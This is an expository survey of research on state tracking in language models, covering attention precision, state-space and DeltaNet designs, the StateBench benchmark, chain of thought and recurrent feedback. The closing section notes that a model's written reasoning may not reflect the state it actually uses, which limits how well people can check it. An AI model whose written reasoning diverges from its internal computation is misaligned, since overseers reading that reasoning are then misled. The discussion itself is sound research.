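For attention, the answer depends on how many bits the model's internal values have. The formal transformers in this analysis have no position vectors, so they have to compute positions from averages. For instance, a head that attends equally to all positions so far gives the first token a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$. With a fixed number of bits, these weights become indistinguishable in a long enough text, so the model can no longer determine which write came last. It can still detect whether a certain token has occurred, which is enough for a switch.

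Logarithmic precision, as in the section on parity, is enough to tell all positions apart and store exact counts. Mixed precision is in between, with a fixed number of bits everywhere except in the attention average.

The table also includes averaging hard attention, an idealised version in which a head divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

| Attention | Precision | What it can solve at every length | Status |
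|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Fixed | r-trivial problems | Proved, but sensitive to how the model adds numbers |
| Softmax | Mixed | Some aperiodic problems, but not all | Proved |
| Softmax | Logarithmic | At most the soluble problems | Conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1; whether it can solve all of them is open |
| Averaging hard | Logarithmic | Exactly the soluble problems | Proved that it solves all of them; conditional that it solves no others |

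The first result can change if the model adds floating-point numbers from left to right and rounds after each addition, because softmax attention can then solve some aperiodic problems even at fixed precision. The second result comes from C-RASP, the counting language described in the section on parity. Softmax attention at mixed precision can solve exactly the problems that have a C-RASP program, and finding the last written bit isn't one of them.

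Averaging hard attention can implement a memory cell in one layer by attending to the latest write. A counter takes eight layers. To count modulo 5, for example, one head per possible increment counts how often that increment has occurred. Later layers reduce these counts modulo 5, multiply each by its increment and add the results. After two 3s and three 4s, the total is 18, so the counter is at 3. This works because the increments can be added in any order.

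### Why a recurrent state isn't enough

State-space models update a state at every token, so one might expect them to do better. Merrill and colleagues tested this expectation in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. The layers they studied have the form

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

where $h_i$ is the state and $x_i$ the input. An early input reaches the current state through the product of all the matrices $A$ since then, so the layer's power depends mainly on how hard that product is to compute.

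In S4, an early state-space model, $A$ is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, $A$ depends on the input but is diagonal, so the product is a separate multiplication for each number in the state. Threshold circuits can compute both products in a fixed number of layers, so S4 and Mamba share the transformer's conjectured limit on S5. An earlier claim that such models can simulate any recurrent network relied on the assumption of infinitely many layers.

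Merrill and colleagues also found two ways around the limit. One is to apply a nonlinear function at every update, which turns the model into an ordinary recurrent network and makes it harder to train in parallel. The other is to let the input determine every entry of $A$. One layer of either kind learned to compose even permutations of five objects at all the lengths tested. S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, but never more than the transformer and often fewer.

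### Gated DeltaNet and negative eigenvalues

A full matrix for every token is expensive. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design used in Olmo Hybrid, instead builds its matrix from one vector and one number:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $S_t$ is a matrix that stores values under keys, $k_t$ is a key vector of length one and $v_t$ is the value to store. The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, lets old contents fade. The number $\beta_t$ determines how much of the old value under $k_t$ the layer erases and how much of the new one it writes. With $\alpha_t = 1$ and $\beta_t = 1$, the layer completely replaces the old value and leaves values under perpendicular keys unchanged, so one layer can implement a memory cell.

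If multiplying a vector by a matrix only scales the vector, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. A negative eigenvalue reverses the vector's direction. The matrix $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ has the eigenvalue $1 - \beta_t$ in the direction of $k_t$ and 1 in all perpendicular directions. The original design keeps $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proposed doubling the range of $\beta_t$. With $\beta_t = 2$, the eigenvalue is −1, so the layer can reverse part of its state. The layer can then compute parity by flipping the sign of a stored number at every 1 and leaving it unchanged at every 0.

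It also lets the layer swap two stored values. If $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, then

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left swaps the two rows of the state. The matrix on the right, with $\beta = 1$, replaces both rows with their average, which loses track of which was which. A permutation that moves more than two objects takes several swaps, so it needs either more layers or more than one such matrix per token. *DeltaProduct* (2025) uses more than one matrix per token.

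Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task and model | Eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | Eigenvalues from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Parity, DeltaNet | 0.017 | 1.000 |
| Modular arithmetic, Mamba | 0.095 | 0.241 |
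| Modular arithmetic, DeltaNet | 0.314 | 0.971 |

When the inputs to the S5 problem were only swaps, a DeltaNet with the wider range learned it with one layer. The original DeltaNet needed five layers to get slightly beyond the training length. With all 120 permutations as inputs, every model failed completely before the sequences reached 30 permutations. Language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters predicted ordinary text about as well with the wider range as with the original one, and the DeltaNet versions predicted code and mathematics better.

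### Whether rounding can replace negative eigenvalues

Grazzi and colleagues also proved that a model of this kind can't compute parity for strings of every length if all its eigenvalues are zero or positive. On a string of 1s, the layer applies the same matrix at every step, so the numbers in its state eventually grow, shrink or settle. At finite precision the state then stops changing, while the right answer keeps alternating between odd and even.

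The StateBench researchers constructed what looks like a counterexample. They take $k = (-0.8, 0.6)$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives a matrix with eigenvalues 0 and 1, and round every product to two decimal places:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 \\ 0.15 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\;A\;} \begin{pmatrix} 0.11 \\ 0.16 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\;A\;} \begin{pmatrix} 0.12 \\ 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

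The state alternates forever, so the model can distinguish odd from even. With exact arithmetic, the state would move to (0.1152, 0.1536) at the first step and stay there.

Both proofs can be right because they make different assumptions. Grazzi and colleagues assume that the model computes its state exactly and then rounds the result, which they call a simplification of what computers do. The counterexample depends on rounding after each multiplication. It shows that the original Gated DeltaNet can solve at least one problem that isn't aperiodic. A separate proof, which stacks memory cells in successive layers, shows that the same design can solve every aperiodic problem. The design's exact place in the hierarchy is still unknown. With the wider range of $\beta$, Gated DeltaNet can solve every finite problem, provided the input starts with a fixed prefix.

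*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) argues that such disagreements are common because researchers leave the arithmetic unspecified. It finds that diagonal state-space models without negative multipliers can't count modulo any even number when they use floating-point numbers, but can count modulo every even number when they use unsigned integers.

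The rounding construction uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places, but language models usually use floating-point numbers. The floating-point result from Nowak and colleagues covers diagonal models like Mamba but not Gated DeltaNet. So neither result shows whether the original Gated DeltaNet could track parity in the number formats people use. In the experiments above, DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues didn't learn such a solution and did little better than guessing on parity. The construction would also be easy to disturb, because its two states differ by only 0.01 in each number.

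### How StateBench generates its tests

Each StateBench problem gives 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables their initial values, updates them many times and asks for all the final values. The researchers first generate a general finite problem that mixes swaps with 1 to 64 overwrites. Each swap consists of three copies through a temporary variable. They then derive the three easier versions by replacing lines:

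- For the soluble version, each copy becomes an addition to the variable's old value, modulo a fixed number.
- For the aperiodic version, each copy becomes an overwrite with the value it would have copied.
- For the r-trivial version, every update sets the variable to its initial value again.

All four versions therefore have the same number of variables, with updates in the same positions. The problems have from about ten to 64,000 updates, with a median of 49. In the longest problems, a final value can depend on a chain of 21,300 updates at the soluble level and 32,100 at the general finite level.

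Each problem comes in six formats, including code, spreadsheet cells, people moving between rooms and "magic numbers" hidden in an essay, as in the RULER tests. Each problem also has one correct and four incorrect final states, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Despite the top level's name, only its problems with 8 or 16 variables strictly need the hardest kind of building block. With two or four variables, the swaps can produce only permutations of at most four objects, and these form a solvable group.

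### Models trained on StateBench

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on problems with up to 64,000 updates. They compared transformers, Gated DeltaNet and hybrids of the two.

| Model | Constants and overwrites | Additions | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position encoding | Gets worse just beyond the training lengths | Fails beyond the training lengths | Not fully learned even at the training lengths |
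| Transformer with rotary encoding | Gets worse at about 10 times the training length | Fails to generalise fully | Not fully learned even at the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 1 | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect at the training lengths, then gets worse |
| Gated DeltaNet, $\beta$ up to 2 | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect at the training lengths and good up to about 10 times that |

The hybrids did about as well as the Gated DeltaNet they contained. The wider range of $\beta$ helped with swaps, as expected, but the models still did much worse than is possible in theory. One reason may be that StateBench uses copies. A single Gated DeltaNet layer can swap two rows in one step but can't copy one stored row over another, because its transition matrix is always symmetric.

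Softmax attention can solve r-trivial problems even at fixed precision, so limited expressivity doesn't explain the transformers' failure on constants. In these samples, every update to a variable repeats the same value, so finding any one update is enough. The transformers evidently learned a method that depended on the length of the text.

The perfect score on additions without negative eigenvalues is the most surprising result. The researchers link it to their rounding construction, but their proof for that construction covers only one simple problem. A good score also doesn't show that the trained models use rounding.

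The way StateBench generates additions may also allow a shortcut. If each addition brings the variable to the value it would have copied, the variables keep moving among a small set of values. Suppose these are 8, 10, 11 and 38, modulo 100. Then "add 27" can only mean a step from 11 to 38, so a model could get the answer from the last addition alone. Testing the same models with random additions would show whether they keep a running total.

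### Open pretrained models

The researchers also tested language models that had not been trained on StateBench. The two largest were Olmo 3 and Olmo 3 Hybrid, each with 7 billion parameters. The others had 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and were trained on the same kind of text. The researchers report each model's best accuracy across the six formats, so the results, if anything, overstate how well the models perform.

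All the models did well on constants except the smallest transformer, which fell to chance on texts longer than the 8,000 tokens used in most of its training. On overwrites, the 7-billion-parameter models reached about 90% accuracy, and every model got worse as the texts got longer. On texts longer than 64,000 tokens, the maximum length in their training, the smallest Gated DeltaNet had the best accuracy, at about 50%.

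On swaps, every model was at chance at every length, including Olmo 3 Hybrid, whose recurrent layers have negative eigenvalues. Its architecture could represent the swaps, but training on ordinary text didn't teach the model to do so. The instruction-tuned models in the section on boxes could handle a single swap of two boxes, so the StateBench result doesn't show that pretrained models can't process swaps at all. But even the shortest StateBench problems have about ten updates, and the model has to get every variable right.

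Scores depended heavily on the format. Small models were almost perfect on constants when the text looked like a RULER test, but close to chance when the same updates were applied to spreadsheet cells. A low score in one format may therefore reflect unfamiliar wording more than an inability to track the state.

### Gemini, Claude and GPT

The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same four levels. These models had to write out the final values instead of choosing among five answers.

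| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| Constants | Strong |
| Overwrites | Strong |
| Additions | Falls to chance as inputs reach 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Swaps | Falls to chance as inputs reach 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

Because the model writes its own answer, chance accuracy is close to zero. Depending on the format, 10,000 to 64,000 tokens contain a few hundred to several thousand updates.

The paper calls these systems reasoning models but doesn't specify whether they could reason in text before answering or use tools, which makes the result hard to interpret. With a code interpreter, a model could solve even the longest problems by running the updates as code. If it could reason in text but not run code, it might have failed because it lost track of the updates or reached its output limit, since writing out thousands of updates takes a lot of text. If it had to answer immediately, the result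 would measure what it can compute in a single pass.

The conjectured limit for S5 doesn't explain the failure on additions, because a model can find a variable's final value from just the last overwrite and the sum of the additions after it, which can be summed in any order. Averaging hard attention can do this with a fixed number of layers. The models' success on overwrites also shows that a theoretical limit at unlimited length may not matter at practical lengths. However, the developers haven't published full details of the models' architectures, so where these architectures fall in the hierarchy is unknown.

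### What the failures mean for reading code

To test whether real code needs the harder kinds of tracking, the researchers unrolled the loops in CruxEval, a benchmark of Python functions with given inputs and outputs. They then measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. In StateBench, the median share is 0.08 for constants and overwrites, 0.76 for additions and 0.75 for swaps. The distribution for CruxEval programs had peaks at both very low and very high shares, which the researchers take as evidence that cyclic state tracking is important in natural code.

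Theory gives this inference only limited support. It links cycles to how sensitivity grows with the length of the input, so it can't be used to classify a single program. For example, a function that builds a string one letter at a time with `s = s + c` is highly sensitive, since changing any intermediate string changes the result. But it involves no cycles, and a model could produce the output by copying the letters in order.

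Few programs contain thousands of updates written out one after another, but a loop can produce that many from a few lines. A simple bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, needs 4,950 swaps to sort a reversed list of 100 items. A model that recognises the algorithm can predict the sorted list without following any of the swaps. If a bug makes the loop stop early, the sorted list is the wrong answer, because the final order depends on which swaps took place. The results on swaps suggest running the program to check a model's prediction in such a case.

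## Writing out intermediate states: chain of thought and recurrent feedback

A model that writes down the state after every update can read its last result from its own text, so it doesn't need a scan or a separate layer for each update. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. The table uses the first five swaps from the section on permutations and starts from ABCDE.

| Swap | Order the model writes |
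|---|---|
| 1↔2 | BACDE |
| 2↔3 | BCADE |
| 4↔5 | BCAED |
| 1↔4 | ECABD |
| 2↔5 | EDABC |

Each row depends only on the row above and one swap. If every swap and every order is a single token, the model generates five tokens. For each one, it looks up the previous order and the next swap, then applies one transition, for a total of ten lookups.

If each letter is a separate token, the model generates 25 tokens and does 50 lookups, two for each letter. It looks up the swap to find the right slot, then copies the letter from that slot of the previous order. For example, the fourth row begins with E because the swap 1↔4 moves the fourth letter of BCAED to the front. In both cases the text gets longer with every swap, but no token requires more layers than the others.

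### The theorem on chain of thought

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that for every regular language, some transformer recognises it by generating $n + 1$ tokens for an input of $n$ tokens. This covers the S5 word problem, because a machine with 120 states can track the order of five objects.

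The proof uses the procedure above. The model writes the states $q_1, q_2, \dots$ one at a time, where $q_k = \delta(q_{k-1}, \sigma_k)$ and $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th update. To compute $q_k$, an attention head fetches $\sigma_k$ and a feed-forward layer applies $\delta$. The model doesn't need to look up $q_{k-1}$ because it is the newest token.

To find the right update, the head has to match the number of states written so far with a position in the input. Merrill and Sabharwal represent a number $x$ by a vector that layer normalisation can produce:

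$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\, 1,\, -x,\, -1)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+1)}}, \qquad \phi(a) \cdot \phi(b) = \frac{ab+1}{\sqrt{(a^2+1)(b^2+1)}}$$

The product is 1 if $a = b$ and smaller otherwise, so the right update gets the highest score. But around position 1,000, the scores of neighbouring positions differ by only about $5 \times 10^{-13}$. The theorem assumes averaging hard attention, which ignores everything below the top score. A softmax head would have to multiply these scores by more than $10^{13}$ to do the same. A trained model might find the update in another way, such as through its position encoding. The theorem also assumes logarithmic precision and a slightly more flexible form of layer normalisation than usual.

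How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length:

| Tokens generated for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need no more than logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to $n$ | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive ones, a much larger class |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

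For the last row, the model simulates a general-purpose computer by writing out only the changes to memory at each step. To read a memory cell, it looks up the latest write to that cell. In the flip-flop experiments, trained transformers made occasional errors on this kind of lookup.

In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe transformers with chain of thought as strictly more powerful than those without. For S5, however, this advantage depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill and Sabharwal also leave open whether models can learn to use the extra steps.

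### How a trained model computes the next state

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-like models on three groups with 60 elements each, including A5. The models read a list of updates and then wrote the state after each one. They learned all three groups on sequences up to 100 times as long as their number of layers. They also stayed accurate on new mixtures of updates after training on sequences that each contained only one type. A shortcut based on the input alone would probably have failed on these mixtures, so the models must have used the states they wrote.

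Patching showed that the answer depended mostly on the feed-forward layers. Some attention heads brought the next update to the position of the last state, but individual heads had little effect on the answer. The 60 states and 60 updates form 3,600 possible pairs, 60 of which lead to each state. Many neurons in the late feed-forward layers were active mainly on the pairs that lead to one particular state. The researchers matched 90% of the neurons in the last layer with a state this way. These layers therefore seem to work like a table of transitions.

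However, the neurons are close to the output, and here the next state is also the next token. Any accurate model has to distinguish the possible tokens somewhere near its output, so it's not very surprising that its last neurons do. The patching is better evidence that these layers carry out the transition.

### False states, skipped steps and longer inputs

Zhang and colleagues then inserted false states into the text. The model's predictions stayed almost perfect when the false state came early, but accuracy fell to 1.7% when it came last. A model that follows the procedure should fail when the last state is false, because in a group, applying the right update to a wrong state always gives another wrong state.

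Training on texts with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%. Probes could then read the true previous state from the model's activations even though the text gave a false one. The researchers suggest that the model retrieves the true state from its activations at the previous step.

A model can also learn to handle skipped steps if they occur in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues left out some of the intermediate states, the model learned to apply up to three updates at once. Probes at the last position could decode the next state and the two after it, with later states appearing in deeper layers.

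Longer inputs were a bigger problem. A model trained on up to 20 updates wrote the entire sequence correctly 99% of the time at 20 updates, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and never at 30. An LSTM was still perfect at 30. The transitions are the same at every length, so the model may be failing to track its position in the list of updates.

### What written reasoning costs

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, a November 2026 preprint by Jeonghoon Lee, tested pretrained models with and without written steps. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B combined two permutations of five objects correctly only 3 times out of 100, and usually repeated the last permutation. If this model can do a scan in a single pass, it didn't do so here.

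With written steps, the model was right 96 times out of 100 on two permutations and every time on sequences of 8, 16 and 32, using about 240 tokens per permutation. It got every state right in 23 of 25 runs at 64 permutations, 6 of 8 at 128 and 1 of 4 at 256. At the per-step error rate seen at 64, about 72% of the runs at 256 should have been right, but four runs are too few to show that the error rate rises with length. No run reached the output limit, so the failures were errors in the reasoning.

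Lee also gave models documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both solved all five of the 1,000-swap documents. The table gives the median number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | 100 swaps | 300 swaps | 1,000 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3,092 | 9,037 | 27,661 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,389 | 8,169 | 15,534 |

Sonnet used about 30 tokens per swap at every length, so its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input, as in the theorem. Sol used 24 per swap in the shortest documents and 16 in the longest. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every 1,000-swap document without giving an answer.

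Output limits also help explain some of the failures on StateBench. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 17 of the 32,000-token addition problems it finished, but it ran out of tokens on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol reached the limit only twice but solved just 1 of 30, so the limit can't explain most of its failures.

### Applying the updates outside the model

A language model can just list who swapped with whom and leave a separate program, which Lee calls a register, to apply the swaps in order using a table of all $120 \times 120$ products. All seven models that he tested this way at every length solved all 15 documents. For Sonnet, the cost of a 1,000-swap document fell from \$0.33 to \$0.15, and the time fell from 136 seconds to 10 with parallel requests, or an estimated 83 without them.

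The register is exact, but it depends on the model reading every event correctly. Lee trained a small component to read events from the activations of an unchanged model with 0.8 billion parameters. The component made no mistakes in 299 texts of 43,687 events each. On another machine, its only error in 299 new texts was misreading event 278 of one text, which made the state wrong for the rest of that text.

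These tests favour the register because every sentence has the same form. A simple text-matching rule also solved all 15 documents, taking under a millisecond on the longest. On questions about ordinary conversations, the register lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy from 94.7% to 86.0%. The study is small, with five room-swap documents per length. Lee's company has not released the trained components.

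### The argument for carrying state inside the network

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that writing out every intermediate state is an inefficient way to make up for a flaw in the architecture. Each time the model updates a state, the state moves to a deeper layer, as in the chains of assignments, until the model runs out of layers. Writing the state as a token makes it available to the first layer again.

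The problem can arise even without many updates. In one of their examples, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first took this to be a river bank, then said the bank very likely had an ATM. A study they cite found that the right meaning of an ambiguous word emerged only in the deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B, where the early layers at later tokens can't read it. Mozer and colleagues think a model should settle and remember such meanings without writing about them, as people do. They acknowledge that newer models make this error much less often.

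They also acknowledge that a transformer can often look up old information instead of updating a state, and that a scan needs only about $\log n$ layers. They reply that the proofs about scans show only that suitable weights exist. They think a model that can track any kind of state indefinitely must process its training texts in order, which gives up much of the transformer's efficiency.

This applies to arbitrary updates, but many useful updates can be combined in parallel. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained a model to combine neighbouring vectors pairwise, as a scan does. After training on up to 40 symbols, the model had perfect accuracy at lengths of 41 to 500 on 18 of 21 regular-language tasks. Mozer and colleagues themselves consider recurrent layers with negative eigenvalues promising, partly because they can be trained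 in parallel.

### Feeding later activations back

If the computation at each position depends on a late layer's output at the previous position, a model can no longer process all positions of a training text at once. Three recent designs handle this differently.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T²MLR*, carry a vector $R_t$ from one token to the next. The model combines $R_{t-1}$ with the input to an early or middle layer, then updates it from the output $h_t$ of a later layer:

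$$R_t = \mathrm{norm}(h_t + R_{t-1})$$

In training, they start with a rough estimate of all these vectors and refine it by running the recurrent layers over the whole text 16 times. This lets them process all positions in parallel, but it takes more computation and only approximates the vectors. When the trained model generates text, the feedback adds at most about 8% to the computation for each token.

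*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) introduces LIFT, a design that feeds the model's next-token probabilities back into the model. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the probabilities also show how likely the other tokens are. For most of training, a teacher model supplies these probabilities in advance, so the model can process all positions in parallel. Afterwards, the model uses its own probabilities.

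In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeat the middle eight layers of a 24-layer model and train the $k$-th repetition to output the state after $k$ moves. The model still processes all positions in parallel within each repetition, but it needs 512 successive repetitions to track 512 moves. Because depth grows with the number of moves, Mozer and colleagues' objection that a repeated block still has limited depth does not apply here.

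The table compares results on tracking permutations of five objects. Lengths are numbers of updates.

| Model | Longest training sequence | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer | 16 | Solves up to 6, at chance from 12 |
| LIFT, with that transformer as teacher | 16 | 100% at 12, about 50% at 16, fails beyond |
| LIFT, with a recurrent teacher | 16 | 96% at 32, 65% at 64 |
| T²MLR, four layers | 32 | Near-perfect up to 32, partly right up to 48 |
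| PAR, 0.5 billion parameters | 32 | 99.5% at 256, 95.5% at 512 |
| Same base model as PAR, writing every state | 32 | 0.8% at 256 and at 512 |

These results can't be ranked because the tasks and models differ too much. T²MLR's task also required looking up a string for each state in a dictionary given in the text, which neither an ordinary transformer nor an LSTM of the same size learned to do. The PAR results cover only swaps and come from a pretrained model.

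LIFT does better on this task because it has a way to pass on the state while reading the input. The number of bits it can pass on doesn't explain the gain, since identifying one of 120 orders takes only about 7. Its best result also depends on a teacher that Tirosh and colleagues had to train sequentially, for eight times as many steps, so in this case the sequential work is moved to another model rather than removed.

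PAR depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues train it. In related tests, training every repetition to produce the final answer, or letting the size of the state vector vary, made the model fail at much shorter lengths. Results also varied between runs, with 7-billion-parameter versions averaging 80.7% after 256 moves and the best run scoring 100%. The model also has to stop at the right time, because its answer deteriorates within a few extra repetitions. A learned stopping signal worked almost as well as giving the model the right number of repetitions.

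The last row of the table shows that a small model doesn't automatically learn to keep writing out states on inputs longer than those it was trained on. It doesn't show that the method is poor in general, since the model did it perfectly at the lengths it was trained on, and Sonnet and Sol could follow 1,000 swaps.

### Whether written states can be checked

One advantage of written states is that people can read them. If a model writes the order after every swap, a short program can check each line against the line before it and find the first mistake. Checking a state inside the network takes probes and interventions.

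However, a model may not use what it has written. Mozer and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Gemini 3 Thinking to think of a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses. The model chose 42 in its reasoning. It correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, but it also answered "lower" to a guess of 42, even though the number it had chosen was still in its input.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the ordinary model depended on the last written state, because a false one ruined its answer. But the model trained on false states could often continue correctly from a wrong line, and the one trained with skipped steps computed states before writing them. A reader could therefore mistake the written line for the state the model was using, or miss steps it had already taken.

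Some recurrent states are readable. LIFT passes on probabilities for ordinary tokens. In PAR, the model's normal output layers can decode an answer from each repetition, and training pushes that answer to match the state after the same number of moves. A researcher could use these answers to check a long series of swaps step by step, though only an intervention would show that the next repetition depends on them.
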